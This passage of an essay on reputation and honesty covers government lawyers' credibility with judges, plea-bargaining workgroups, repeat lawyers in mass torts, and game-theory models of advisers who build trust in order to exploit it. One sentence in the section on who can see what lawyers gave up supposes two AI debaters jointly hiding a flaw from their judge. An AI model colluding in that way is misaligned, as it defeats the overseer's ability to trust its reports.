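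O'Hearn pointed to violations of court orders in other districts as well as her own. The distrust also spread through rulings. In May 2026 Judge Mary McElroy of Rhode Island, a Trump appointee, blocked a subpoena for a hospital's records on transgender children and accused the department of withholding information and misrepresenting facts. She quoted Kasubhai's sentence and wrote that she shared the sentiment. The two judges sit on opposite coasts, but McElroy could learn of his experience by reading his opinion, whereas a private lawyer's bad reputation usually spreads by gossip, which rarely reaches across the country.

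Some judges remember earlier cases in their own courts. In November 2026 Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui dismissed charges against two former FBI officials because the government had not shown probable cause (Vance, 2026, *When Judges Can No Longer Trust The Justice Department*). He called the prosecution part of "a line of botched, politicized cases" that his court had seen (quoted in Drudge Retort, 2026, *Judge Rips White House for 'Weaponization'*).

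Other judges have allowed challengers to look beyond the government's file. *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*, published in the online law journal Just Security, describes a lawsuit over mass layoffs at the Department of Education. The government told the court the layoffs would improve efficiency, but officials had said publicly that they wanted to close the department. The judge ordered the government to complete its file, add the material behind the decision and submit to limited discovery about the real reason for the layoffs. Judges have also been less willing to give government lawyers extra time, and Just Security suggests that distrust may be part of the reason.

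Just Security had found 90 cases by March 2026 in which courts expressed distrust of the government's factual statements. In July, ProPublica counted more than 40 that explicitly mentioned the presumption of regularity. Both counts collect examples of distrust, so we can't infer from them what share of judges or cases these examples represent. About half of ProPublica's cases came from districts such as Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where judges nominated by Democratic presidents hear many of the challenges to the administration.

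The counts also don't show that every false statement was a lie. In one case, government paperwork listed a 2009 marijuana conviction for a detainee who would have been four years old at the time. The judge blamed persistent "sloppiness". Careless errors also damage trust, because a judge has little reason to rely on a statement that even an honest lawyer hasn't checked.

### What the survey of judges can show

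The most widely quoted measure of lost trust is *Erosion of the rule of law in Trump's second term* (2026), a survey by Bright Line Watch, which polls experts on the state of American democracy, and a project at UCLA's law school. Between 19 February and 6 March 2026, they asked legal experts whether the federal government still merits the presumption in court that its officials "act lawfully and in good faith absent clear evidence to the contrary". About one in five said it does. The share was 41 percent among federal judges, 24 percent among elite lawyers and 17 percent among law professors.

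The 41 percent figure for judges comes from very few people. Bright Line Watch invited 1,434 federal judges, and 21 answered at least one question. With so few respondents, 41 percent can only mean that 7 out of 17 agreed. Even if those 17 had been a random sample, the share among all federal judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 64 percent, and they were not a random sample. Two-thirds of the judges who took part had senior status, which comes late in a judicial career, and judges with strong feelings about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

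The lawyers and professors were more numerous, at 113 and 193, but fewer than 5 percent of those invited in either group responded. Most were also legal liberals, which the survey defined as people who think the Supreme Court should follow the Constitution's present-day meaning. Only 14 percent of liberals thought the government still deserved the presumption, compared with 56 percent of legal conservatives. A more balanced sample would have raised the overall figure of one in five.

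Bright Line Watch had not surveyed legal experts before, so the answers can't show how far trust had fallen. The closest comparison comes from a question about how often the department's political appointees mislead federal judges. Among the experts, 86 percent answered somewhat or very often for the second Trump administration, and 6 percent did for the Biden administration. Among legal conservatives, the figures were 50 and 24 percent, but the group was too small for that difference to be statistically reliable. The survey is good evidence that distrust is widespread among the lawyers and academics who chose to reply, but weak evidence about judges, for whom the rulings are more informative.

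### The department's defence and the Supreme Court

The department rejects the accusation. Its spokesperson, Kiersten Pels, told ProPublica that it "stands firmly behind the professionalism and good faith of its attorneys". The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Losing Trust in Justice Dept., Judges Call Out Its Lawyers' Behavior*, a summary of a news report, says the department has dismissed critical judges as "rogue" or "activist". Pels also pointed out that when Faruqui criticised prosecutors in September 2025 for getting an indictment through a local court, the district's chief judge overruled his order. In the voter-roll appeals, a department lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that there was no "hidden motive", according to California Insider's *Ninth Circuit Hears DOJ Appeal Over Oregon, California Refusal to Hand Over*.

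Jeremy Fogel, a former federal judge, told ProPublica that the dispute felt more like a political conflict between two branches of government than the normal workings of the courts. But politics does not explain all of the rulings. Judges in Rhode Island, Indiana and Ohio who were appointed by Republican presidents, two of them by Trump, have also refused to accept the government's account of its actions.

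The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. *Trump v. Cook* (2026) concerned the president's attempt to remove a Federal Reserve governor, which the law allows only for cause. Solicitor General John Sauer argued that the Court should presume the president had acted properly, as it had "for 112 years". Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, replied that the Court's review was deferential but that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed, arguing that precedent required the Court to presume that the president's reasons were valid and had a basis in fact.

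Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* treats the decision as a major step away from the presumption. It acknowledges that the Court may instead have only set a high standard for removing Federal Reserve officials, given the Fed's special role. The principle behind Roberts's phrase about naiveté is older than the recent loss of trust, since he also used the phrase in 2019, when the first Trump administration gave a false reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

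The Supreme Court has repeatedly granted the administration's emergency requests to let its policies continue during lawsuits, despite claims that the government was acting irregularly. The Nation (2026) argues in an opinion piece that the Court has embraced the presumption of regularity while lower courts reject it. The emergency orders are only indirect evidence, since the government can win one for reasons unrelated to its honesty. But if the Supreme Court keeps trusting the government, distrust in the lower courts harms the government less.

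Judges' ordinary trust in the department has also survived the worst news coverage. Courts that presume officials acted properly often have no reason to say so, which makes such rulings hard to count. ProPublica writes that the government invokes the presumption often and almost always succeeds. According to Litman's *The Impossible Plight of a DOJ Lawyer in the Trump Administration*, even Judge Ana Reyes, who wrote one of the harshest opinions of 2026, began by trusting the department.

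Judge Reyes's case concerned a public golf course in Washington. Department lawyers' statements to her about the government's plans contradicted the president's posts, and she decided to believe the president. Naham reported in *Golf course judge snaps as DOJ lawyer invokes 'presumption of regularity'* that a department lawyer argued at a later hearing that the administration was "entitled" to the presumption of regularity. Reyes did not accept this, and then questioned the claim that a seawall needed urgent repair, since officials had known about the problem since 2011.

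### Why the threat of lost trust was not enough

Individual lawyers and officials decide what the department tells a judge, and many of them had more to lose by being candid, even though the department as a whole seems to have had strong reason to protect its reputation. It will be in federal court for as long as there is a federal government, and judges remember how it behaves.

Erez Reuveni had worked at the department for fourteen years when he admitted to Judge Paula Xinis, in April 2025, that the government had wrongly deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador. Litman, a former prosecutor and a critic of the administration, writes that Xinis praised his candour and that the department fired him within days, after he refused to sign a brief he said misrepresented the facts. Gilson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyer stands to lose a fee premium by giving in to a client, whereas Reuveni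 lost his salary by refusing to give in to his employer. His colleagues could see that the department would punish candour much sooner than judges would punish a lack of it.

A private lawyer can also refuse a client or spread the risk across many clients. The department's lawyers represent only the government, including agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security, and can avoid following an unreasonable instruction only by resigning or risking dismissal. Litman thinks the president's positions are so hard to defend that they push both loyalists and career lawyers into making implausible claims.

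The officials who give the instructions may gain even if the judge later stops believing the government. Abrego Garcia, for example, was already in a Salvadoran prison when a court ordered the government to bring him back. An official who wants a policy carried out quickly gets the gain g at once, while the loss of trust builds up over years and falls partly on later administrations. The discount factor δ in the inequality may be low, because political appointees usually leave long before the department's reputation recovers.

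The department's lawyers also share a reputation. In the earlier numerical example, an expected loss of 3.6 was enough to deter a deception that gained 3. If a hundred lawyers share one reputation and the loss is spread evenly across their later cases, the lawyer who misled the judge bears an expected loss of only 0.036. That lawyer now benefits from the same deception, although the group still loses more than it gains on average. The department could correct this by punishing its own lawyers for misleading judges, but that works only if its leaders want their lawyers to be candid.

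Mergen fears that judges will begin to doubt the department in "boring" cases, which make up most of its work. A lawyer defending a building permit would then have to prove things that judges used to accept, because of what a colleague said about a deportation flight. Judges could avoid some of this unfairness by assessing each lawyer separately, and some seem to try. ProPublica reports that Faruqui aimed his 2025 criticism at senior officials, not at the prosecutor in front of him. One lawyer in the Bright Line Watch survey called the top of the department "abysmal" but thought its ordinary prosecutors were still doing their job.

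But judging lawyers separately does not solve the problem when the false information comes from an agency. A government lawyer who honestly repeats what immigration officers have said can still mislead the court, and the judge learns only that an honest lawyer's statements may be false. O'Hearn's requirement of sworn statements from people with personal knowledge addresses this directly, though it makes more work for everyone.

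Staff turnover makes a shared reputation harder to maintain. ProPublica describes an exodus of experienced lawyers from the department. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that often sues the government, hired ten litigators in a single year, eight of them from the department. People who had spent careers building trust with judges left, and their replacements had done less to build it. Some of the departures probably resulted from the conflict with judges and also added to it. The lawyers who stayed each had more work, which makes honest mistakes more likely, and fear of losing judges' trust can't prevent mistakes that nobody has time to notice.

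Judges' loss of trust in the department may do some good. Just Security reports the argument that the presumption of regularity was always too generous, since no other party in court receives it, and that checking the government's claims may be necessary to keep the government honest. Judges who demand evidence catch more deceptions, so a judge who distrusts the department may give it stronger reasons to tell the truth than one who believes whatever it says, though every case takes more work.

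Just Security leaves open whether a later administration could win back the old trust. The economist Jean Tirole showed in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) why recovery may be slow. When outsiders know a group's record better than they know its individual members, they distrust newcomers because of what earlier members did. Newcomers then have less to gain from behaving well. A future government lawyer who truthfully tells a judge where a detainee is may still have to find an officer to swear to it.

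## Plea bargaining and mass torts: when opposing lawyers cooperate at their clients' expense

A judge who stops trusting government lawyers can demand sworn statements, but a client who doubts her own lawyer has fewer options, because she probably hired the lawyer for knowledge she lacks. Gilson and Mnookin admitted that this is a problem for their theory, which relies on opposing lawyers to report each other's misconduct, because nobody reports it when both lawyers misbehave together.

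In the litigation game, two lawyers in such a "conspiracy of agents" could prolong the dispute, leave each client with $35 instead of $50, and collect the clients' combined loss of $30 as hourly fees. They could do this without planning it, if each answered the other's unnecessary motions with more unnecessary motions and told the client that the other side was being unreasonable.

Lawyers who do not bill by the hour may gain from fighting too little. Suppose a lawyer who keeps a third of whatever the client recovers could raise a settlement from $90,000 to $100,000 with 50 more hours of work. The client would gain about $6,700, but the lawyer would earn only about $67 an hour and might prefer to start on the next case. A defence lawyer on a flat fee earns nothing for extra hours. If the opposing lawyer is also in a hurry, both save work by agreeing quickly, and neither has much reason to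 tell their clients what a longer fight might have won.

Gilson and Mnookin mention several remedies. Courts could punish colluding lawyers more severely, to make up for rarely catching them. If the chance of being caught falls from one in two to one in twenty, the penalty must be ten times larger to deter as much. A client could also employ someone to watch the lawyer, as large companies do when they use in-house lawyers to supervise outside ones. A law firm may also watch its own lawyers to some extent, since one member's misconduct can damage the whole firm's reputation. But a firm that divides profits according to hours billed gives its lawyers more reason to collude.

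These remedies do little for a person accused of burglary or a patient with a faulty hip implant, who rarely has a second lawyer to check on the first.

### The courtroom workgroup

Prosecutors and defence lawyers in an American criminal court may deal with each other many times a week. *Felony Justice* (1977), a study of courts in Baltimore, Chicago and Detroit by the political scientists James Eisenstein and Herbert Jacob, describes the people who staff a courtroom as a workgroup. Its core members are the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, but not the defendant, who passes through only once. The members have different jobs, but they depend on each other and all want to get through the caseload without unpleasant surprises. A guilty plea helps them do this because it is quicker and more predictable than a trial, and they know roughly what sentence will follow.

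Eisenstein and Jacob argued that familiarity makes negotiation easier, and that courtrooms whose staff keep changing rely more on formal procedure. Negotiation is now the norm almost everywhere. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court reported that 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state convictions came from guilty pleas.

Familiarity between opposing lawyers can help a defendant whose lawyer has a reputation for honesty. Suppose a defence lawyer tells the prosecutor that her client only drove the car and did not know about the gun. The prosecutor could spend days checking, but if the lawyer made similar claims in forty earlier cases and they all turned out to be true, the prosecutor may reduce the charge that morning. A lawyer who had bluffed in those cases would not persuade the prosecutor with the same true claim.

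The same relationship also gives the lawyer a reason not to fight. Suppose the police found the gun in an illegal search. A motion to exclude it would take up a day of everyone's time and cut her client's expected sentence by six months. But it would also annoy the prosecutor, who would then ask for an extra month for each of the lawyer's next ten clients. If the lawyer cares about all her clients equally, she will not file the motion. Nobody has bribed her, and she may be right that her clients as a group are better off. But she owed her loyalty in this case to this client, who may never learn that she gave up a chance to shorten his sentence for the sake of future clients.

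Changes in sentencing have probably made this worse. *Galanter's Analysis of the "Limits of Legal Change"* (2021), a chapter on criminal courts, describes how legislatures gave prosecutors more power by creating more crimes, mandatory minimum sentences and longer prison terms, and how the courts allowed it. Defence lawyers have more to lose by annoying a prosecutor who can add more to a sentence or take more off it.

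### Blumberg and Skolnick

Abraham Blumberg, a sociologist who had practised criminal law, thought defence lawyers had come to serve the court more than their clients. In *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game* (1967), an account of a large city court, he called the defence lawyer a "double agent". Clients seldom paid willingly once a case was over, so judges helped private defence lawyers collect their fees by postponing cases until the client or his family had paid. The lawyers in turn delivered a steady supply of guilty pleas, and some made a show of effort in court so that clients would feel they had got something for their money.

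Blumberg also had answers from 724 men who had pleaded guilty. More than half said that their own lawyer had been the first to suggest the plea, and far fewer named the prosecutor or the judge. This is weak evidence of betrayal, because a good lawyer whose client is plainly guilty would probably raise the subject first too. Blumberg had no comparable group of men who were tried, so we can't tell from his figures whether the 724 would have done better at trial. The postponements are stronger evidence, because the court granted them as a favour to the lawyers and they were no use to a client waiting in jail.

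Jerome Skolnick, another sociologist, published *Social Control in the Adversary System* in the same year, after observing prosecutors and defence lawyers in California. He saw similar pressure to cooperate but was less inclined to think it harmed clients. Defence lawyers believed that good relations with the prosecutor got most clients better terms. Public defenders, the salaried lawyers who represent people too poor to hire one, worked closely with prosecutors, and their clients did not seem to fare clearly worse than those of private lawyers.

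Blumberg describes defendants as the targets of a swindle, but in Skolnick's account many get roughly the deal a well-informed client would have chosen. If Skolnick was right, cooperation mostly harms a minority of defendants, such as innocent people and those with a good legal objection to the evidence. An average over all defendants could easily hide that harm.

### What later studies found

Milton Heumann's *Plea Bargaining* (1978) used interviews in Connecticut to examine why defence lawyers cooperate. New lawyers expected to fight, but they learned that most of their clients had no real defence, and that prosecutors and judges were less accommodating to lawyers who filed motions for the sake of it. Heumann also compared courts with heavy and light caseloads and found trials about equally rare in both, so overwork is unlikely to be the main explanation.

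Peter Nardulli's *Insider Justice* (1986) looked at felony cases in nine counties and found little sign that the clients of courthouse regulars got better or worse results than other defendants. This suggests that familiarity doesn't have a large effect in either direction, although good and bad effects could also cancel out.

The best evidence on defence lawyers comes from Philadelphia, where the courts assigned public defenders to one in five murder defendants, effectively at random. Most of the others got private lawyers appointed by judges. James Anderson and Paul Heaton compared the two groups in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012). Public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19 percent, the chance of a life sentence by 62 percent and the expected time in prison by 24 percent.

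Public defenders also deal with prosecutors regularly, but they still got much better results than appointed lawyers. Anderson and Heaton point to the appointed lawyers' low pay and their dependence on judges for future appointments. The public defenders also had more resources, including colleagues and investigators, and the study cannot separate these causes. But it suggests that who controls a lawyer's income may matter more than how often the lawyer meets the other side. The patent lawyers in Uribe and colleagues' study also seemed to protect whichever reputation their next job depended on.

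### The same lawyers in one mass tort after another

When thousands of people sue over the same drug or medical device, a panel of judges can send all the federal cases to one judge for the stages before trial, a process called multidistrict litigation. That judge cannot deal with hundreds of plaintiffs' lawyers, so the judge appoints a few to lead, and they negotiate a settlement for everyone. In principle, unresolved cases then go back to their original courts for trial. *Repeat Players in Multidistrict Litigation* (Burch and Williams, 2017) reports that only 2.9 percent had gone back by the end of 2013. Multidistrict cases grew from 16 percent of the federal civil caseload in 2002 to 36 percent in 2014.

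Burch and Williams collected the names of the lead lawyers on both sides of 73 product liability and sales practices proceedings that were pending in May 2013. Together, these proceedings contained about 312,500 lawsuits. Burch and Williams counted a lawyer as a repeat player if he or she held more than one leadership position in the data.

| | Leadership positions | Share held by repeat lawyers | Share held by repeat firms |
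|---|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiffs' side** | 1,221 | 62.8% | 78% |
| **Defence side** | 414 | 17.6% | 82.3% |

The low figure for individual defence lawyers is a little misleading, because companies hire firms, which may put different partners in charge of different cases. On the plaintiffs' side, 50 lawyers held 30 percent of the positions. Some of this repetition comes from one judge, who appointed the same 62 lawyers in four related proceedings over pelvic implants. If we count those four as one, the plaintiffs' figures fall to 54.9 percent for lawyers and 73.2 percent for firms.

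Burch and Williams then drew a network linking lawyers to the proceedings they had helped to lead. Nearly all the lawyers were connected, directly or through others. Only two small proceedings, over Porsche coolant tubes and contaminated blood products, shared no lead lawyers with the rest. They measured each lawyer's importance in several ways, such as the number of connections and how often the lawyer lay on the shortest path between two others. Much the same group ranked highest on each measure, and every proceeding that settled had at least one of the five best-connected lawyers among its leaders.

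A connection in this network means only that two lawyers held positions in the same proceeding. They might be friends or dislike each other. Burch and Williams call the analysis exploratory and do not claim it holds for every kind of case.

The evidence is better on why a lawyer in this network would hesitate to object to a bad deal. Judges choosing lead lawyers look for people who cooperate. In the litigation over one hip implant, the judge emailed other judges the list of applicants and asked whom he should not appoint. In a price-fixing case over lithium batteries, a plaintiffs' lawyer recommended his group because it "works collegially and cooperatively with every single person sitting at that defense table". A defence lawyer confirmed that he had never had a problem with any of them.

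Lead lawyers can also influence what other plaintiffs' lawyers earn. Lawyers who do work on behalf of everyone are paid a "common-benefit fee", and judges often let the lead lawyers help decide how to divide it. In the litigation over the contraceptive NuvaRing, the lead lawyers' three firms received $7.4 million of the $10.1 million awarded, though they may well have done most of the work. A lawyer who wants a share next time has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the lead lawyers. Burch's (2019) *Mass Tort Deals* compares the group to a cartel, because its members enforce their own norms and financially penalize those who break them.

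### The suspect settlement terms

According to Burch (2020), 34 of the 73 proceedings ended in private settlements outside class actions, and the terms were publicly available in only 10. Three of those 10 produced two settlements each, so there were 13 to examine, covering more than 65,000 federal lawsuits. Burch and Williams found that every settlement they could examine contained at least one term that pushed claimants to accept, which benefits the defendant by ending the litigation. Nearly all also contained a term that increased the lead lawyers' fees.

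One common term lets the defendant cancel the deal unless a certain share of claimants accept it. According to the abstract quoted in Public Citizen's *The role of repeat players in aggregated litigation*, such terms tie the financial interests of every plaintiffs' lawyer to the defendant's ability to close the case. For example, in the 2007 settlement over the painkiller Vioxx, the manufacturer, Merck, offered $4.85 billion but could withdraw if fewer than 85 percent of claimants accepted. Participating lawyers had to recommend the offer to all their eligible clients and, where the ethics rules allowed, stop representing anyone who refused. A client who wanted independent advice about the offer would have needed another lawyer.

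Burch and Williams also object to lead lawyers negotiating their own fees with the defendant. A lawyer who receives a share of the settlement normally earns more only when the clients do. But suppose the lead lawyers would get 6 percent of a $100 million settlement, and the defendant instead offers $90 million plus a separate $5 million fee for them. Their share falls by $0.6 million, but they gain the $5 million fee. The defendant saves $5 million, and the claimants receive $9.4 million less.

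Some settlements return unclaimed money to the defendant. Elizabeth Burch has elsewhere criticised the settlement over Propulsid, a heartburn drug. Of the 6,012 people who took part, only 37 received any money. They shared about $6.5 million, while the lead lawyers received $27 million. Many of the other claims may have been too weak to deserve payment, but that would make it harder to justify paying the lawyers about four times what the claimants got.

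Burch and Williams say they cannot show whether repeat players get better or worse results for clients, because few alternative settlements are available for comparison. A comparison with newcomers isn't possible either, because all the settled proceedings involved at least one top repeat player. The settlement terms show that the lawyers had opportunities to gain at their clients' expense, but the terms alone don't prove collusion, and similar ones appear in class actions.

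### The case for experienced lawyers

*It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (Bradt and Rave, 2019) argues that critics have underestimated what repeat players do for one-shotters. Plaintiffs buy legal services, but they also sell peace to the defendant. A company facing 10,000 claims might pay an average of $50,000 per claim to settle them separately and $60,000 per claim to settle nearly all of them at once, because it could then stop paying for lawyers and tell its investors that the matter was over. Neither a single plaintiff nor rival lawyers who refuse to work together can sell that peace. On this view, a settlement term requiring most claimants to accept could make the higher price possible.

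They also argue that plaintiffs need experienced lawyers because the defendant will have them regardless. They compare lead lawyers to the investment banks that take companies public. The best banks all have conflicts of interest, because they gained their experience working for many repeat clients. Burch and Williams accept part of this argument. They say experienced lawyers understand the science, know what earlier cases paid and can stop a defendant from exploiting the plaintiffs' ignorance.

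Galanter thought that a lawyer for one-shotters could never fully match a repeat player on the other side. A company can give up something in one case to gain more in later ones, but a lawyer is not supposed to sacrifice one client for another. Bradt and Rave reply that multidistrict litigation lets lead lawyers make some of these trades, though each plaintiff's right to refuse a settlement limits how far they can go. They concede that the freedom that makes these lawyers most useful to plaintiffs as a group also makes them most dangerous to individual plaintiffs. A criminal defence lawyer makes the same kind of trade when she leaves a good motion unfiled to help her next ten clients.

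The argument about peace convincingly explains why a united group can get more money in total, but it is less convincing about who receives the extra money. If a defendant will pay $100 million more for peace, the lead lawyers could pass it on to claimants or take much of it in fees, and claimants have no rival offer to compare. A badly injured plaintiff also learns little from an average payment, since a jury might have awarded them far more. The right to refuse really protects only someone who knows this, and under terms like those in Vioxx, the client's own lawyer has a reason not to explain it.

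Bradt and Rave also worry that defendants will use the criticism of repeat players to win rule changes that leave plaintiffs with weaker lawyers. This is a fair warning about some of the proposed reforms, but it doesn't justify keeping settlement terms secret.

### Who can see what the lawyers gave up

It's often impossible to tell useful cooperation from collusion by looking at what the lawyers did. A defense lawyer might drop a hopeless motion to save everyone's time or drop a good one to please the prosecutor, and in both cases the record contains no motion. To tell these cases apart, someone other than the opposing lawyers has to know what outcome the client could have gotten.

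Galin Frye, the defendant in *Missouri v. Frye*, was charged with driving without a valid licence. The prosecutor offered him a deal with a recommended sentence of 90 days in jail, but his lawyer never told him and the offer expired. Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and received three years in prison. The lawyer's failure was neglect, not collusion, but it shows that a client may not know he has been offered a deal. The prosecutor had made this offer in a letter, which another lawyer could find, but an offer made in a courthouse corridor might have left no record.

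In a class action, a judge must find the settlement fair, reasonable and adequate, and class members can object or appeal. Rival lawyers can also earn money by finding people who would do better outside the class. Burch and Williams note that appeals courts have repeatedly overturned deals that served the lawyers better than the class. Private settlements in multidistrict litigation lack these protections, and potential rivals there may need the lead lawyers' goodwill. Gluck and Burch (2021), in *MDL Revolution*, list transparency and reviewability among the things compromised when judges pursue a settlement.

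Bradt and Rave want judges to tell claimants whether an offer is fair and to warn them about disloyal lawyers. Claimants would then have an informed adviser who earns nothing from the deal. But the judge has other reasons to want a settlement. Burch and Williams describe a stigma attached to sending cases back for trial, and in a criminal court the judge belongs to the workgroup. Even a judge with no such interest learns about the case mainly from the lawyers, and so could miss a problem that both sides kept quiet about. A judge of two AI debaters would have the same difficulty if both kept quiet about a flaw.

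Publishing the settlement terms would at least let people outside the case examine them. The terms were not public in 24 of the 34 privately settled proceedings that Burch counted, so a claimant in a later case who suspected a bad deal could not compare it with them.

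## An adviser who tells the truth until the stakes rise: Sobel's model and its successors

A claimant who cannot compare her settlement with others can decide whether to trust the lawyer who recommends it by asking whether the lawyer's earlier advice turned out to be right. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analysed the value of such a record to a listener who does not know the adviser's motives. In his model, advisers become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point they may benefit from exploiting that credibility with a lie.

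### A friend or an enemy

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) describes the adviser in Sobel's game as either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are the opposite of the listener's. A simplified two-period version is enough to show how the enemy behaves.

In each period the listener chooses between two options. Each is equally likely to be right, and only the adviser knows which one is. The listener gains the stake by choosing correctly and loses it by choosing wrongly, while an adviser who is an enemy gains whatever the listener loses and loses whatever the listener gains. The listener then finds out which option was right. The stakes are s₁ in the first period and s₂ in the second, and both players know them from the start. The listener thinks the adviser is more likely a friend than an enemy, so follows the advice.

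In the second period an enemy always lies, because there is no later period to protect. In the first period he has two choices. He can lie and gain s₁, but the listener will then recognise him as an enemy, ignore his second piece of advice and choose at random, which gives him 0 on average. Or he can tell the truth, lose s₁, and lie in the second period for a gain of s₂. With a discount factor δ, telling the truth first is at least as good when

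$$\delta s_2 - s_1 \ge s_1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta s_2 \ge 2s_1.$$

Suppose δ = 1 and s₁ = 1. If s₂ = 3, the enemy tells the truth first and ends up with 2, more than the 1 he would get by lying immediately. If s₂ = 1.5, telling the truth first would leave him with only 0.5, so he lies immediately.

When s₂ = 3, a friend and an enemy would both make a truthful first statement, so a listener who began 80 percent sure that the adviser was a friend is still 80 percent sure after hearing one. When s₂ = 1.5, only a friend would make it, so the listener can be certain. A record of honesty is therefore good evidence only if an enemy would have wanted to lie at the time. An enemy may give accurate advice on small matters for a long time so that the listener will believe one large lie. He also does more harm by waiting. The listener loses 2 over the two periods when s₂ = 3, but only 1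 when s₂ = 1.5.

This differs from the deterrence condition for advocates, in which a trusted advocate gains something in every later case without lying. Sobel's enemy benefits from trust only by abusing it. If the stakes never change, he lies in the first period, no matter how many periods are left.

A listener who controls the stakes can use this. Suppose they rise from 1 to 1.5, 2.25 and then 3.375. An enemy who waits for the last period gains 3.375 but has already given up 4.75 by telling the truth in the first three, so he does better to lie at the beginning, when the lie harms the listener least. The same holds for any number of periods if each period's stakes are less than twice the previous period's. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies a related game in which either the adviser or the listener controls the stakes, but the listener has the private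 information about how far their interests conflict.

An enemy can sometimes win over a suspicious listener too. Suppose the listener thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the adviser is a friend, and the stakes are 1 for the first piece of advice and 3 for the second. If enemies always told the truth first, the listener would learn nothing from a true statement and would ignore the second piece of advice. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth first only two times in three. A true statement then raises the chance that the adviser is a friend to 50 percent, just enough to make the listener willing to follow the second piece of advice. If the listener follows it two times in three, the enemy expects 1 whether he lies or tells the truth first, so he has no reason to change his behaviour.

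In all these examples the adviser never makes an honest mistake, so one false statement is enough to expose an enemy. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque's 1992 model gives advisers imperfect information, so an enemy can pass off a lie as an error. He sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

### A well-meaning adviser who lies

Sobel assumed that a friend tells the truth, but Morris showed that a friend who cares about her reputation may not. One of his examples is a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who thinks her country should improve relations with Cuba. If she says so, the government may conclude that she is soft on communism and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore advise against better relations so that the government will listen to her later.

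In Morris's model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The adviser sees a signal that is usually right. A good adviser wants what the listener wants, but a bad one always wants the listener to believe the truth is 1. The listener hears the advice, acts on it, learns the truth and revises his opinion of the adviser before they play a second time.

Because bad advisers say 1 more often than good ones, saying 1 damages an adviser's reputation even when it is correct. Suppose signals are right three times in four, half of all advisers are bad, and bad advisers care equally about both periods. Bad advisers then always say 1. If a good adviser says 1 and is right, the listener's estimate of the probability that she is good falls from 50 to 43 percent. If she says 1 and is wrong, it falls to 20 percent. If she says 0, it rises to 100 percent even if she is wrong, because bad advisers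 never say 0.

A good adviser whose signal is 1 must therefore choose between helping with today's decision and keeping her influence over the next one. In this example, Morris's formulas imply that she tells the truth unless the second decision matters about 12 times as much as the first, so a moderate concern for reputation does no harm. But once she sometimes says 0 despite a signal of 1, saying 1 makes an adviser look even more suspect, and the listener learns less from hearing 0. If the second decision is important enough, the first-period advice conveys no information, though Morris points out that this happens only when the first decision matters relatively little.

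The result depends on the listener knowing which option a bad adviser favors. In Sobel's model, by contrast, the enemy wants the listener to be wrong whichever option is right, so neither answer looks suspicious and a friend loses nothing by telling the truth. The result also depends on advisers being fallible and unable to prove what they saw. If they never made mistakes, a false statement would expose a bad adviser, and good and bad advisers alike could have reason to tell the truth in the first period.

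In Morris's model, a bad adviser who worries about her reputation may give less biased advice, and the listener may learn which kind of adviser he has. These benefits can outweigh the loss of the information that good advisers hold back, so Morris does not conclude that listeners should ignore reputations.

The patent lawyers in Uribe and colleagues' study seem to have fought former collaborators to look loyal, and in doing so they may likewise have acted against the interests of the clients whose trust they wanted.

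### The mechanic nobody hires

Ely and Välimäki (2003) showed in *Bad Reputation* that an honest expert's wish to look good can destroy all the gains from trade. Their example is a car mechanic, and Wolitzky (2024) explains it step by step in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of MIT lecture slides.

Each motorist visits the mechanic at most once. The car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The motorist gains 1 from the right repair and loses 2 from the wrong one (the argument works whenever the loss is larger than the gain). A good mechanic has the same payoffs as his customers, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists can see which repairs the mechanic made but not what the cars needed.

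A good mechanic may by chance get a long series of cars that need new engines. After enough replacements, motorists will conclude that he is bad and stop coming. Suppose one more replacement would drive them away, and the next car needs an engine. If he replaces it, he gains 1 now and never works again. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he loses 2 now but proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic would never do one. He can then gain 1 from every later customer, which is worth δ/(1−δ). He does better with the tune-up when δ is above 0.75.

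A motorist who arrives at this point expects a tune-up whatever the car needs, and stays away. The mechanic therefore loses his business one engine replacement sooner, so he has the same temptation with the previous customer, who also stays away. The same reasoning applies back to the first customer, so nobody ever hires him, even if the initial chance that he was bad was tiny.

This version of the proof assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic once they know he is good. Without that assumption, he may get some work, but the gains for him and his customers shrink towards zero as he becomes more patient. Patience here gives a good mechanic more reason to make the wrong repair, even though it makes an advocate easier to deter from lying.

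Part of the problem is that each motorist comes only once, so none has a reason to accept a bad repair to keep an honest mechanic in business. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. A company with a hundred delivery vans could accept one useless tune-up if it then knew which mechanic to trust with the other vans. A judge who hears the same lawyers for years is probably more like that company than like a motorist who comes once.

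Mechanics who make the right repair regardless of how it affects their reputation would also help. Wolitzky describes later work in which Ely, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine added such mechanics to the model. With the payoffs used here, motorists always hire if more than a third of mechanics are of this kind. When these mechanics are rare, they prevent the market from failing only if bad mechanics are far rarer.

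There is some experimental evidence that people behave as the good mechanic does. In *Doing Bad to Look Good*, Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues found that participants cared about their image but behaved badly only when a good image could earn them more in future interactions.

### Reputations that fade

A reputation for good conduct may not last if others see that conduct only imperfectly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who deals with a series of short-lived ones. The long-lived player may be a committed type, who always behaves in the same way, or a normal type, who behaves that way only when it is in the player's interest. The short-lived players see only signals of the long-lived player's actions, and these signals are sometimes misleading.

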